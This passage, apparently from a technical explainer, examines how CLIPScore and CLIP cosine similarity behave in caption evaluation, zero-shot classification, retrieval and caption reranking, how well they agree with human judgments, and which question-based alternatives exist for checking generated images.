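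Here I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) is the information in the image, and I(v; t) is the information they share. Suppose a prompt contains 16 units of information. A plain image with 25 units, 12 of them shared with the prompt, scores 12 / √(16 × 25), or 0.60. A richer image with 100 units, 14 of them shared, covers more of the prompt but scores only 14 / √(16 × 100), or 0.35.

Ba and colleagues state the approximation without deriving it. It would be exact if an embedding listed features as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and if all features carried equal information. CLIP's embeddings don't meet these conditions. Ba and colleagues themselves say that CLIP's training makes the encoders extract only minimal information from an image. If so, much of the detail that the text doesn't mention would never reach the embedding and could not lower the score.

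The optimum of the training loss gives a better reason to expect some penalty. If 10% of people would caption a photograph "a dog", perhaps only 1% would do so with a brass band behind the dog, because most would now mention the band. The ratio falls to a tenth, which lowers the cosine by about 0.023. Finer fur or softer light would barely lower it, because few people would change their caption. On this account, the penalty depends on how much an added detail would change how people caption the image.

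Ba and colleagues' data show at most a weak penalty. They took pairs of generated images, one of which people had preferred, and added a third that a current generator had made from a more detailed version of the prompt. CLIP scored this richer image above the preferred one in 52.8% of cases and above the rejected one in 63.8%. If the penalty were dominant, both figures would be below 50%.

CLIPScore could still penalize extra detail without this showing in the figures, because the richer images came from strong generators, which may have followed the prompt better and so made up for any loss. A cleaner test would keep the generator and the requested content fixed and vary only the extra detail. At 52.8%, though, CLIPScore is close to useless for choosing between a good image and a more elaborate one.

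Ba and colleagues' remedy is to divide the score by a threshold and cap the result at 1. If an image already fits the prompt, added detail then doesn't lower the result as long as the score stays above the threshold. They use these capped scores to train a new model. But using a single threshold for all prompts has the same problem as a fixed pass mark.

### Margins against a contrasting text

Comparing each image with a second text avoids part of the problem. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, study videos that leave out part of what the prompt asked for. Someone who asks for "a snowy beach with waves" may get a tropical beach instead. They write a second prompt for what the generator tends to produce, here "a tropical beach with waves", and compute a margin:

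margin = cos(frame, requested prompt) − cos(frame, simpler prompt)

They average this over the frames of the video. A positive margin means that the video resembles the request more than the simpler scene.

At the optimum of CLIP's loss, the subtraction cancels the constant and p(image), and the scaled margin equals the natural logarithm of p(image | request) / p(image | simpler prompt). If a frame has a cosine of 0.31 with the snowy prompt and 0.27 with the tropical one, the margin of 0.04, multiplied by 100, gives 4, so the frame would be about 55 times as likely under the first text as under the second. A margin of zero would mean that the frame is equally likely under both texts, a natural dividing line that a raw score lacks. Additional detail that is equally likely under both texts also cancels, so the margin should reduce any penalty on rich images.

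How useful a margin is depends on how well CLIP can tell the two texts apart. Kang and Zwicker generated eight videos per type of failure from the simpler prompts and compared them with both texts. For rare combinations such as the snowy beach, the videos were more similar to the simpler prompt, as they should be. For negations such as "a highway at sunset with no vehicles", the two similarities didn't differ, because CLIP is insensitive to words like "no". The size of a margin also depends on how different the two texts are, so 0.04 for one pair need not mean the same as 0.04 for another.

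### Thresholds with a known error rate

Someone who needs a pass/fail threshold can set it using examples people have already judged. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025) does this for captions, using conformal risk control to choose a threshold that keeps a given type of error below a set limit with high probability.

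One method turns a single CLIPScore into a range of scores by repeatedly hiding random parts of the image and random words of the caption. Pairing ten versions of the image with ten of the caption, for example, gives 100 scores. If these vary widely, the original score deserves less trust.

The same procedure can locate mistakes. If a photograph of a dog on a beach is captioned "a cat on a beach", hiding "cat" will probably raise the score and hiding "beach" will lower it. Gomes and colleagues average the change for each word, convert the average to a fixed scale, and mark the word as wrong if the result exceeds a threshold.

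They choose that threshold with a calibration set of captions whose wrong words are known. For each possible threshold, they measure the error rate, such as the share of marked words that are actually correct. They then compute a cautious upper estimate of the true rate, which allows for the limited size of the set. They pick the lowest threshold for which this estimate is within the limit both at that threshold and at all higher ones. With a limit of 20% and a confidence of 90%, the selected threshold has at least a 90% chance of keeping the true error rate within 20%.

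The guarantee applies to the average over many captions, so it doesn't make the verdict on any single caption 80% certain. It also requires new material to resemble the calibration set, and Gomes and colleagues warn that it fails if the two differ too much. A threshold calibrated on short captions of everyday photographs would need to be recalibrated with new judged examples before use on long prompts and generated images.

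## How is the same score used to classify, search and choose captions?

CLIPScore uses cosine similarity to grade one image against one text. A program can use the same similarity to label a photograph, find a picture for a search phrase or pick the best of several captions. It computes the cosine for every candidate label, image or caption and ranks the candidates from highest to lowest.

Ranking candidates is less sensitive to errors than grading them, because an error that shifts every candidate's cosine by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. Errors that affect only some candidates can still change the order, and these errors differ between classification, search and caption choice.

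### Zero-shot classification

An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of labels from labelled photographs. CLIP can work with any list of labels without further training, so this use is called zero-shot classification. The program turns each label into a sentence, such as "A photo of a husky", and computes the cosine between each sentence and the photograph. It then multiplies the cosines by CLIP's learned scaling factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies a softmax. The softmax, also used in CLIP's training, raises *e* to each value and divides each result by their total.

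Suppose that a photograph of a husky has cosines of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22 with three labels. Subtracting 30 from every scaled value keeps the numbers small and doesn't affect the result:

| Label | Cosine | Cosine × 100 | *e* to the power of (value − 30) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky | 0.30 | 30 | 1 | 95% |
| Wolf | 0.27 | 27 | 0.0498 | 5% |
| Bus | 0.22 | 22 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

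A gap of 0.01 between two cosines multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7, and a gap of 0.03 multiplies them by about 20. A difference between two CLIPScores that looks negligible can therefore decide how an image is classified.

If blurring the photograph lowers all three cosines by 0.05, the shares stay the same, although the CLIPScore for the correct label drops from 0.75 to 0.625. This means you can't tell from the shares when none of the labels fit. A photograph of a cat with cosines of 0.20, 0.17 and 0.12 would also be labelled "husky" with a share of 95%. The share also depends on which other labels are on the list. For the original photograph, adding "Alaskan malamute" with a cosine of 0.30 would cut the husky's share to 49%.

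An error in a single label can change the order. If the wording of the wolf label raised its cosine by 0.04, "wolf" would rank first.

The program encodes the labels once and reuses their embeddings for every photograph. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) uses the same formula and calls the label embeddings class prototypes, because each one serves as a model example of its class.

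In 2021 the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the correct label was among its top five for 95%. Its 76.2% accuracy matched that of the original ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. Radford and colleagues used none of those photographs as training examples for this test. An earlier zero-shot method had reached 11.5%. Careful wording of the label sentences accounted for almost 5 percentage points of CLIP's result.

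Radford and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings. On average, these needed four labelled photographs per class to match the zero-shot method. Their explanation is that a label names the concept directly, whereas a photograph of a dog on a sofa could just as well be an example of a sofa. The number needed ranged from less than one to 184, depending on the dataset. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite images, on counting objects and on judging the distance to the nearest car.

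Newer models do considerably better on ImageNet. *Clipstral* (2026), a paper from Mistral AI, compares 14 models with public weights. Meta's PE-Core-G scores highest on ImageNet, at 85.2%. The paper's figures are slightly high because each is the best result across several image sizes and resizing methods. In a separate comparison, *IronViT* (2026) finds that PE-Core and Google's SigLIP2 have the highest zero-shot averages across ImageNet and four of its variants.

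Small details remain a problem. *Clipstral* introduces a test with 191 large photographs, averaging 2,246 by 1,583 pixels. Each has one correct caption and one to three false ones that describe the same scene with a detail changed, such as white statues on a bridge instead of golden ones. People chose correctly 98.6% of the time, but every model was within 10 percentage points of chance when it had to use the whole photograph. This test is much closer than ImageNet to checking a generated image, where the scene is often right and one detail is wrong.

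### Cross-modal retrieval

When someone searches a photo collection with words, the text stays fixed and the candidates are images. This is one direction of cross-modal retrieval, and the other is finding a caption for a given image. The program encodes all the images in advance and stores their embeddings. When someone types a query, the program encodes it, computes its cosine with every stored embedding and returns the highest-scoring images, which are the query's nearest neighbours.

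The usual measure of success is recall at *k*, the share of queries with a correct item among the top *k* results. If the correct photographs for five queries are in positions 1, 3, 1, 12 and 7, recall at 1 is 40%, recall at 5 is 60% and recall at 10 is 80%.

The table shows recall at 1 on two standard collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and COCO. The 2021 figures come from Radford and colleagues and the 2026 figures from *Clipstral*:

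| Search | CLIP, 2021 | Best model with two separate encoders, 2026 | Best model overall, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flickr30k, image to caption | 88.0% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| Flickr30k, caption to image | 68.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| COCO, image to caption | 58.4% | 75.6% | 80.4% |
| COCO, caption to image | 37.8% | 59.9% | 61.1% |

Finding a caption is easier partly because each image has several correct captions and any of them counts. The best model overall is Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, which uses one large vision-language model to embed both images and texts. However, it gets only 79.5% on ImageNet, well behind PE-Core-G, so a model that is good at ranking captions isn't necessarily as good at ranking labels.

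Recall can also be too strict. Two photographs of surfers may fit a caption equally well, but only the one that came with the caption counts as correct.

When one query is compared with many images, an error that depends only on the text doesn't change the ranking. The earlier example "A photo from our trip" could never have a cosine above 0.26, but that limit applies equally to every photograph in the collection. Errors specific to an image do affect the ranking, so a photograph with unusually high cosines for all kinds of text would turn up in too many searches. Some photograph also always ranks first, even if nothing in the collection is suitable.

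Changing the embeddings can raise the average cosine between images and captions without improving the search rankings. In *Linear Alignment of Vision-language Models for Image Captioning*, Paischer, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2023) tried to bring CLIP's image embeddings closer to its text embeddings by multiplying each image embedding by a table of numbers fitted to captioned photographs. In searches from image to caption on COCO, the best-fitting version raised the average cosine from 0.297 to 0.699, but recall at 1 fell from 60.7% to 33.3%. In searches from caption to image, the average cosine also more than doubled, but recall at 1 rose from 34.3% to 41.5%.

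Paischer and colleagues suggest that the adjustment raised the cosines of all captions that suited an image, so the image's own captions no longer stood out. This did not matter for their purpose, because they wanted captions of similar pictures to give to a language model as material for a new caption. The adjustment raised the CIDEr of the new captions, multiplied by 100, from 92.2 to 108.3.

Their figures also show that a backbone with higher cosines is not necessarily better at searching. In image-to-caption searches on COCO without any adjustment, ViT-B/32 had a higher average cosine than RN50x64, a larger CLIP model (0.343 compared with 0.297), but a lower recall at 1 (52.3% compared with 60.7%).

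### Two reasons why a search fails

Low recall doesn't show why a search failed. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes in three collections of historical photographs: German colonial photographs, the work of the Catalan press photographer Josep Maria Sagarra, and FAIR Photos, which combines pictures from several European institutions. Each photograph has subject terms from a thesaurus that museums and archives use, and each search uses one of these terms as its query.

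For each term, they computed two measures of cosine similarity. The first is the mean cosine between pairs of photographs with that term, which shows how tightly the photographs cluster. The second is the cosine between the term's text embedding and the average embedding of its photographs, which shows how close the label is to them.

Across the collections, the distance between a label and the average of its photographs was almost unrelated to how scattered the photographs were (rank correlation −0.03). Photographs of "featherwork" and "fishing tackle" form tight clusters far from their labels, while photographs of "generals" are scattered but their average is close to the label. The photographs of "drumheads" are scattered, and their label is also far away.

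Sebastian and colleagues divided the terms at the median of each measure and compared the quality of the searches. They used NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for relevant photographs among the first ten results, with more credit for higher positions:

| Photographs | Label | German colonial | Sagarra | FAIR Photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustered | Close | 0.144 | 0.233 | 0.444 |
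| Scattered | Close | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.315 |
| Clustered | Far | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.162 |
| Scattered | Far | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.114 |

A distant label did more harm than scattered photographs in every collection. In two of the three, terms with a distant label and tightly clustered photographs did even worse than terms with both problems. Sebastian and colleagues explain that a label far from a tight cluster is far from all the photographs, whereas a few scattered photographs may be near the label by chance.

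However, the label's closeness is itself an absolute score, and a label with low cosines to all photographs could still rank them correctly. A search depends on whether the label is closer to its own photographs than to the others. Subtracting the label's average cosine with the other photographs from this score would probably give a more precise diagnosis.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Sebastian and colleagues trained CLIP further on some of the photographs, and the average NDCG@10 on the rest rose from 0.114 to as much as 0.259. The training mainly moved labels closer to their photographs and did little to make the photographs cluster. For a term like "featherwork", further training or a differently worded query may therefore be enough. For "generals", letting people pick one suitable photograph and search for similar ones may work better.

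### Choosing the best of several captions

Captioning programs can produce many captions for one image. Caption reranking uses CLIP to choose among them by computing the cosine similarity between the image and each caption and keeping the caption with the highest score.

Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues (2022), in *LAION COCO*, used CLIP to choose captions for 600 million web images. For each image, the captioning model BLIP wrote 40 captions, CLIP's ViT-L/14 model selected the best five, and its RN50x64 model chose one of those. A small language model then corrected the chosen caption's grammar and punctuation.

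On a scale from 0 to 5, evaluators gave 100 of the generated captions an average of 3.89 and 100 captions that people had written for COCO an average of 3.98. In a second round, the evaluators took 47.5% of 400 generated captions for human work. These are good results, but they don't show how much CLIP contributed, because nobody rated captions picked at random from the 40. The selected captions also included some failures, such as "An older man having a heart attack, with his hand on the chest."

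Other projects combine the ranking with a minimum score. *Exploring Multi-Grained Concept Annotations for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) has a captioning model write ten captions per image and drops those with a cosine below 0.25, fewer than 5 words or more than 25. It keeps the highest-scoring caption of the rest. If none remain, the program tries again up to ten times, then takes the caption with the highest cosine, even if that is below 0.25. This fallback is sensible because the image itself may be why every caption scores low.

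CLIP scores can also guide a model as it writes. *Seeing is Believing* (2024) uses them to keep vision-language models from describing things that aren't in the picture. The model proposes several next sentences, and the program continues only with the candidate texts whose sentences score best. The method scores whole sentences because CLIP can't meaningfully score half a phrase.

Since all candidates describe the same image, any error that depends only on the image cancels out, as it does in classification. A blurred photograph lowers the scores of all its captions, but the best one still scores highest. The ranking does, however, depend on how common each caption is. At the optimum of CLIP's training, the score ranks captions by p(text | image) / p(text). This favours rare, specific captions, which can score highest even when they are wrong.

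Take a photograph of an Alaskan malamute, a breed that people often confuse with the husky. The probabilities here are invented:

| Caption | p(text given image) | p(text) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A dog" | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| "A husky" | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |

"A husky" is wrong, and people would write it for this photograph only a tenth as often as "A dog". But its ratio is ten times as high, so its cosine similarity is 0.023 higher and reranking would choose it.

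### More specific captions score higher

An experiment by Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, shows what a preference for specific captions does to the metrics. Their captioning model didn't use CLIP. They made it favour captions with a high value of

p(text) × [p(text | image) / p(text)]^γ

Because of CLIP's training loss, its score estimates the ratio in brackets. With γ = 1, the formula reduces to p(text | image), and the model writes what people would most probably write. Higher values of γ give the ratio more weight. For the malamute, "A dog" is favored ten to one over "A husky" at γ = 1, the two tie at γ = 2, and "A husky" is favored ten to one at γ = 3.

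Kornblith and colleagues measured the captions for COCO images in three ways. The column "Right image found" gives the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first among the test images. CIDEr, the reference-based metric, is again multiplied by 100:

| γ | CLIPScore | Right image found | CIDEr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.775 | 26.5% | 126.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.796 | 36.6% | 113.2 |
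| 2 | 0.808 | 44.6% | 78.6 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 49.4% | 41.7 |
| 4 | 0.782 | 44.7% | 17.3 |

Between γ = 1 and γ = 2, both CLIP-based measures improved while CIDEr fell by more than a third. The captions became more specific, with "crested cranes" replacing "birds", but not longer (they averaged 9.6 words at γ = 1 and 9.3 at γ = 2). This specificity lowers CIDEr because most people write "birds". At γ = 3, the captions contained repeated words and nonsense such as "misshappi", yet CLIPScore was as high as at γ = 2.

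In a test on photographs of 120 dog breeds, making captions more specific also produced more wrong breed names. At γ = 1, only 1.9% of captions named one of the breeds, and 61.7% of those names were right. At γ = 2, 42.4% named a breed, and 58.5% of the names were right. The share of all captions with a correct breed therefore rose from about 1% to 25%, while the share with a wrong one rose from under 1% to 18%.

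People saw much less improvement than the CLIP-based measures indicated, and much less decline than CIDEr indicated. When one survey asked about both qualities, people slightly more often called the γ = 1 captions "better" (50.5% to 46.6%) and the γ = 2 captions "more descriptive" (52.7% to 45.8%). When separate groups of questions covered the two qualities, neither difference was significant. Readers therefore saw no clear improvement despite a gain of 0.033 in CLIPScore.

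Reranking also makes the captions harder to evaluate later with CLIPScore. Choosing the highest-scoring of 40 captions raises the average CLIPScore even if the captions are no better, because some score high by chance. Paischer and colleagues, who also let CLIP pick the final caption, warn that using CLIP both to write and to grade captions may reinforce its weaknesses. They used different CLIP encoders for the two tasks. Human ratings or a different kind of metric would be a more independent check.

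Newer projects often use a larger vision-language model to choose captions instead. *RubiCap* (2026) uses one to rate five captions for accuracy, completeness, clarity and invented content. The total score is the average of the first three ratings minus 1.5 times the invented-content rating, so it explicitly penalizes details that are specific but false.

*HalDec-Bench* (2025) includes the comparison with random selection that was missing for LAION-COCO, although it scored captions with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL rather than CLIPScore. It used these scores to select about 1 million of 5 million generated captions, then trained CLIP on them. Compared with training on randomly selected captions, this raised recall at 5 on COCO from 56.3% to 58.6% for finding images and from 75.8% to 77.1% for finding captions. On the smaller collection Flickr8k, recall at 5 rose from 81.7% to 84.1%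 for images but fell from 93.6% to 93.0% for captions.

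## How well does it agree with people about captions?

When CLIPScore appeared, it matched human judgments of plain photo descriptions better than the usual reference-based metrics did, although it used no reference captions. It did much worse on captions that go beyond what the picture shows, and newer metrics have since matched human judgments better.

### Ratings of single captions

Hessel and colleagues used three collections in which people had rated individual captions. For Flickr8K-Expert, experts graded 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors), with three grades per pair. For Flickr8K-CF, crowd workers gave yes-or-no judgments on about 48,000 pairs, and each pair's rating was its share of yes answers. Composite has about 12,000 ratings of captions for photographs from COCO and two Flickr collections.

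The first three columns of numbers show Kendall's tau with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The other two show pairwise accuracy on collections described below. Where a FOIL cell has two figures, they are for one and four reference captions:

| Metric | Flickr8K-Expert | Flickr8K-CF | Composite | Pascal-50S | FOIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 16.9 | 30.6 | 72.6% | 66.5% / 82.6% |
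| METEOR | 41.8 | 22.2 | 38.9 | 80.1% | 78.8% / 85.4% |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 24.6 | 37.7 | 79.6% | 82.5% / 90.6% |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 24.4 | 40.3 | 78.7% | 75.5% / 86.1% |
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 34.4 | 53.8 | 80.7% | 87.2% |
| RefCLIPScore | 53.0 | 36.4 | 55.4 | 83.1% | 91.0% / 92.6% |

If no ratings were tied, a correlation of 51.2 would mean the metric ordered about 76% of pairs the same way people did. Many ratings are tied, so this is only a rough guide.

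CLIPScore's lead over the best earlier metric was small. ViLBERTScore-F, which uses the image as well as the references, reached 50.1 on Flickr8K-Expert and 52.4 on Composite.

These correlations depend heavily on how researchers compute them. Averaging the three grades for each pair in Flickr8K-Expert, instead of treating them as separate ratings, raises SPICE's correlation from 44.9 to 52.9. In Composite, one of the rated captions is also a reference, and leaving it among the references raises RefCLIPScore's correlation from 55.4 to 60.0. Kendall's tau also has two versions, which treat ties differently. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 34.4 for CLIPScore on Flickr8K-CF with one version and 17.7 with the other. A newer metric's apparent lead may therefore come from a different calculation.

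### Choosing the better of two captions

Pascal-50S has 4,000 pairs of captions, with 48 human votes on each pair. CLIPScore agreed with the majority on 80.7% of pairs, but this average combines very easy and very hard choices. When people had written both captions and one was wrong, CLIPScore agreed with the majority 99.3% of the time. It agreed 96.4% of the time when a human caption was paired with a machine caption of the same image, and 70.4% when machines had written both. When both captions were human and correct, it agreed only 56.5% of the time, compared with 65.1% for CIDEr.

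The voters saw a reference caption instead of the photograph, which probably helped the metrics that compare texts. With the standard 48 votes per pair, CLIPScore leads METEOR by only 0.6 points overall. Hessel and colleagues first found a gap of 5.5 points (83.7% to 78.2%) because they used a set of 11 votes per pair by mistake. They switched to the standard set after another researcher reported the discrepancy in 2022.

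FOIL tests whether a metric gives a lower score to a caption that names a wrong object. It pairs correct COCO captions with copies in which one noun is replaced by a similar one, such as "motorcycle" with "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score in 87.2% of about 32,000 pairs. Among reference-based metrics given one reference, only BERTScore, which compares texts by their embeddings, did better, at 88.6%. With four references, CIDEr and BERTScore both did clearly better, at 90.6% and 92.1%. Extra references help because the wrong word "bicycle" is easier to detect when four people have independently written "motorcycle".

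A swapped noun is also a favourable test for CLIP, which is much weaker on colours, counts and negation.

### Photographs that CLIP had never seen

The test photographs came from the web, like CLIP's training data, so CLIP might have scored their captions well partly because it had seen the photographs before. Hessel and colleagues therefore collected 250 of their own photographs of everyday subjects, such as animals, streets and landscapes, that had never been online. Two programs captioned each one, and three of the researchers independently chose the more accurate caption. CLIPScore gave the higher score to the majority's choice for 86% of the photographs, while agreement among the researchers was 93%.

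CLIP can't have memorised these photographs, so its success here must come from something that carries over to new images. But the test doesn't show how much memorisation contributed to the results on Flickr and COCO. Measuring that would require comparable captions, judged in the same way, for photographs that CLIP had seen. Hessel and colleagues say that their test can't definitively rule out memorisation as the reason CLIP works well. The new photographs also resembled those on Flickr, so the test shows little about unfamiliar kinds of images.

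CLIPScore's 86% is less impressive because simple rules would also have agreed with the raters most of the time. Choosing the shorter caption would have matched their preference 72% of the time. Always choosing the caption from one of the two programs, a commercial service from Microsoft, would have matched it 81% of the time. That is about 5 points below CLIPScore, a difference of roughly a dozen photographs.

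### Captions that do more than describe

Four further tests used unusual images or captions. One used 2,800 alt-texts from Twitter, which describe images for people who can't see them. Experts had rated the alt-texts for usefulness, and CLIPScore's correlation with their ratings was 48.4. The best purely reference-based metric reached 15, while text length alone reached 25. However, the collection had no proper references, so the reference-based metrics compared each alt-text with the text of the tweet, which often doesn't describe the picture.

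The second test used clip art of two cartoon children playing outdoors. CLIPScore did worse than the reference-based metrics but far better than the 53% it got when the images were shuffled, so its scores depended partly on the content of the drawings, even though they look nothing like photographs.

CLIPScore did much worse on news captions. People compared pairs of machine-written captions for *New York Times* photographs and chose the one closer to the published caption. METEOR agreed with them 93% of the time and CLIPScore only 65%. For a photograph of a room, CLIPScore gave a higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor", while people preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The published caption explained that the home was on a tour organised by the League, which nobody could tell from the photograph. CLIPScore did better when the picture contained a clue,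 as when it matched black-and-white photographs to earlier dates or recognised Muhammad Ali.

The last test compared plain descriptions with comments written in a given personality, such as dramatic or sympathetic. People found the personality comment more engaging 65% of the time, but CLIPScore gave the plain description a higher score 80% of the time. When both captions were personality comments, its ranking matched people's in 57% of cases, no better than a rule based on length. CIDEr, BLEU-4 and SPICE did worse, at 51% to 53%.

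CLIPScore tends to be higher for captions that describe what a viewer could check in the picture. This fits the ratio that CLIP learns to estimate, p(text | image) / p(text). Mentioning the Junior League raises that ratio only if the photograph makes the mention more likely, and a photograph of a dining room hardly does. CLIPScore is therefore useful for catching invented objects, but it is a poor guide to whether a caption is informative or fun to read. Hessel and colleagues advise against evaluating news captions without reference captions.

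### Twelve systems are too few

Researchers often want to rank captioning systems rather than single captions. The standard test for this used 12 systems from the 2015 COCO contest, two of which had submitted identical captions. CLIPScore's rank correlation was 0.59 with the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human-written one, and 0.63 with the share that people thought a human had written.

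Hessel and colleagues warn against relying on such figures. They simulated a meaningless metric that gives each system a random score, tried it ten times and kept the best result. Over 1,000 repetitions, they report an average correlation of 0.91. That looks too high, because random scores for 12 systems give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.30, so the best of ten should average about 0.45. A correlation of 0.91 is closer to the best of all 10,000 tries. The warning still holds, since 0.45 from random scores is uncomfortably close to CLIPScore's 0.59. SPICE's often-quoted 0.88 comes from the same contest, with 15 teams, and deserves similar caution.

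"CLIPScore: A Reference-free Evaluation Metric for Image Captioning" also tests which metrics are worth reporting together. The test starts with no metrics and repeatedly adds whichever of ten most improves a prediction of the human ratings. CLIPScore always came first on Composite and Flickr8K-Expert, followed by ViLBERTScore-F. The third was usually BERTScore on Composite and always SPICE on Flickr8K-Expert, so comparing captions with reference captions still added information. For plain descriptions, the paper recommends reporting at least one metric that uses the image and one strong reference-based metric, such as CLIPScore with SPICE.

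### Where it ranks now

CLIPScore is now well behind the best metrics. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 metrics. On Flickr8K-Expert, CLIPScore came 26th with a score of 51.4, and none of the seven metrics below it uses the image. Koyama and colleagues' Rigel came first with 59.9. Rigel is a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters, trained further on human ratings. Without reference captions, it picks the true caption in 98.7% of FOIL pairs.

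Part of the gap comes from CLIPScore's old backbone. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, computed the same score with newer CLIP models. The correlation on Flickr8K-Expert rose from 51.5 with ViT-B/32 to 56.6 with Apple's ViT-H/14, which was trained on 5 billion pairs. *DISCODE* (2025) lists 55.7 for FLEUR, a metric that gets its rating from a vision-language model, here one with 72 billion parameters. On Composite, however, FLEUR reached 65.7 and Apple's CLIP only 55.9, and small differences between their versions of the collection can't explain a gap that large.

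Zhang and colleagues also show that a single correlation mixes two abilities. One is detection, or telling captions with the lowest human rating from the rest. The other is ranking the rest by quality. The correlation is an exact weighted sum:

tau = *a* × (2 × AUC − 1) + *b* × (tau among the remaining captions)

AUC is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen better caption above a randomly chosen lowest-rated one, and the weights *a* and *b* depend on the collection. On Polaris, a recent collection, the best metric had an AUC of 0.967 and a tau of 0.33 among the remaining captions. With *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.55, detecting the lowest-rated captions contributes 0.42 and ranking the rest contributes 0.18, for a total of 0.60. About 70% of the total comes from detecting the lowest-rated captions, most of which are obvious mismatches.

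On some datasets, CLIPScore's agreement with people depends largely on detecting bad captions. On Polaris, Nebula and Spica, three related collections, it agrees with human ratings better than BLEU-1, which counts matching words, when all captions are included, but worse when the lowest-rated captions are removed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, so it has little basis for ranking captions that all fit the image. RefCLIPScore recovers most or all of the difference, which supports the old advice to use reference captions as well. On Flickr8K-Expert, however, CLIPScore stays far ahead of BLEU-1 even among the better captions.

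One advantage of CLIPScore over metrics trained on human ratings is that it can't have memorised the ratings in a test. Zhang and colleagues found 68% of the Polaris test ratings in the training data of Pearl, one such metric. When they retrained Pearl without the test captions, its correlation on Polaris fell from 61.3 to 57.6. The best results on the three recent collections came from general vision-language models that hadn't been trained on human ratings of captions and were used to rate each caption from 0 to 9.

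### Long, detailed captions

Most captions in these collections have about ten words, whereas current vision-language models often write whole paragraphs. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, collected more than 6,000 human verdicts on pairs of detailed descriptions by 14 such models and by people. Each verdict was a win for one side or a tie:

| Judge | Same verdict as people | Rank correlation for models |
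| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| Longer description wins | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, without references | 62.8% | 0.93 |

CLIPScore did slightly worse than chance, since there were three possible verdicts and random guessing with the same rate of ties would have matched people's verdicts at least a third of the time. It also tended to rank the better models lower. Two people agreed with each other in 68.3% of cases, which was more often than even GPT-4o agreed with people.

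*SPECS* (2025) attributes the poor agreement to CLIP's limit of 77 tokens and its weak handling of how words combine. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the score built on a CLIP model for longer text still matched only 40.0% of verdicts and had a negative rank correlation (−0.23).

A second study, *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025), was less unfavourable to CLIPScore. It had people rate captions averaging over 100 words for several qualities. On one of its two test sets, CLIPScore had a correlation of 24.5 with the ratings for completeness and 18.6 with those for correctness. Human raters reached 56.1 and 46.6, and GPT-4o, without reference captions, reached 54.1 and 36.8. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results gets around the token limit, but it lowered the correlation for completeness to −8.6, probably because averaging doesn't raise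 a caption's score for covering more of the picture.

The two studies' results probably differ because of the captions they compared. Matsuda and colleagues included older captioning models, so some captions were clearly worse than others. The models in CapArena mostly got the main content right, so CLIPScore had to rank their captions by the details.

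## How well does it judge generated images, and what do slower metrics add?

Images made from the same prompt tend to differ mainly in the details, like the long captions in CapArena. CLIPScore does worst when a prompt combines several objects, colours or numbers. On such prompts, metrics based on a vision-language model's answers to questions about the image usually match human judgments better, but they take much longer to run and also make mistakes.

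### Four ways to check one image

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a white dog and a red bus", but the generated image shows a red dog beside a white bus. The CLIPScore may barely drop, because the image still contains a dog, a bus, something white and something red. Four well-known alternatives test for this mistake more directly. The questions and scores in this example are invented, but the procedures are real.

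TIFA has a language model turn the prompt into multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, each with the answer expected if the image matches the prompt. Here the questions might be "Is there a dog?", "Is there a bus?", "What colour is the dog?" and "What colour is the bus?" A vision-language model then answers them from the image. Its answers to the two colour questions don't match the expected ones, so the score is 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

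DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) works similarly but uses only yes-or-no questions, some of which depend on others. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) explains that a question counts as satisfied only if the questions it depends on are satisfied too. This helps if the image shows a white cat and a red bus. The vision-language model may answer yes because of the cat when asked whether the dog is white, which would raise the score to 3 out of 4. DSG ignores that answer because there is no dog, so the score stays at 2 out of 4.

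VQAScore needs only one question. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, insert the prompt into "Does this figure show '...'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", which might be 0.15 for the image with swapped colours and 0.90 for a correct one.

Lin and colleagues trained a model for this purpose, CLIP-FlanT5, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model of about 11 billion parameters. The language model receives many tokens from the image encoder instead of a single embedding, and processes them together with the question. CLIP-FlanT5 does much better than CLIPScore, which suggests that CLIP's image encoder picks up a good deal of detail that CLIPScore can't use when it compares two embeddings.

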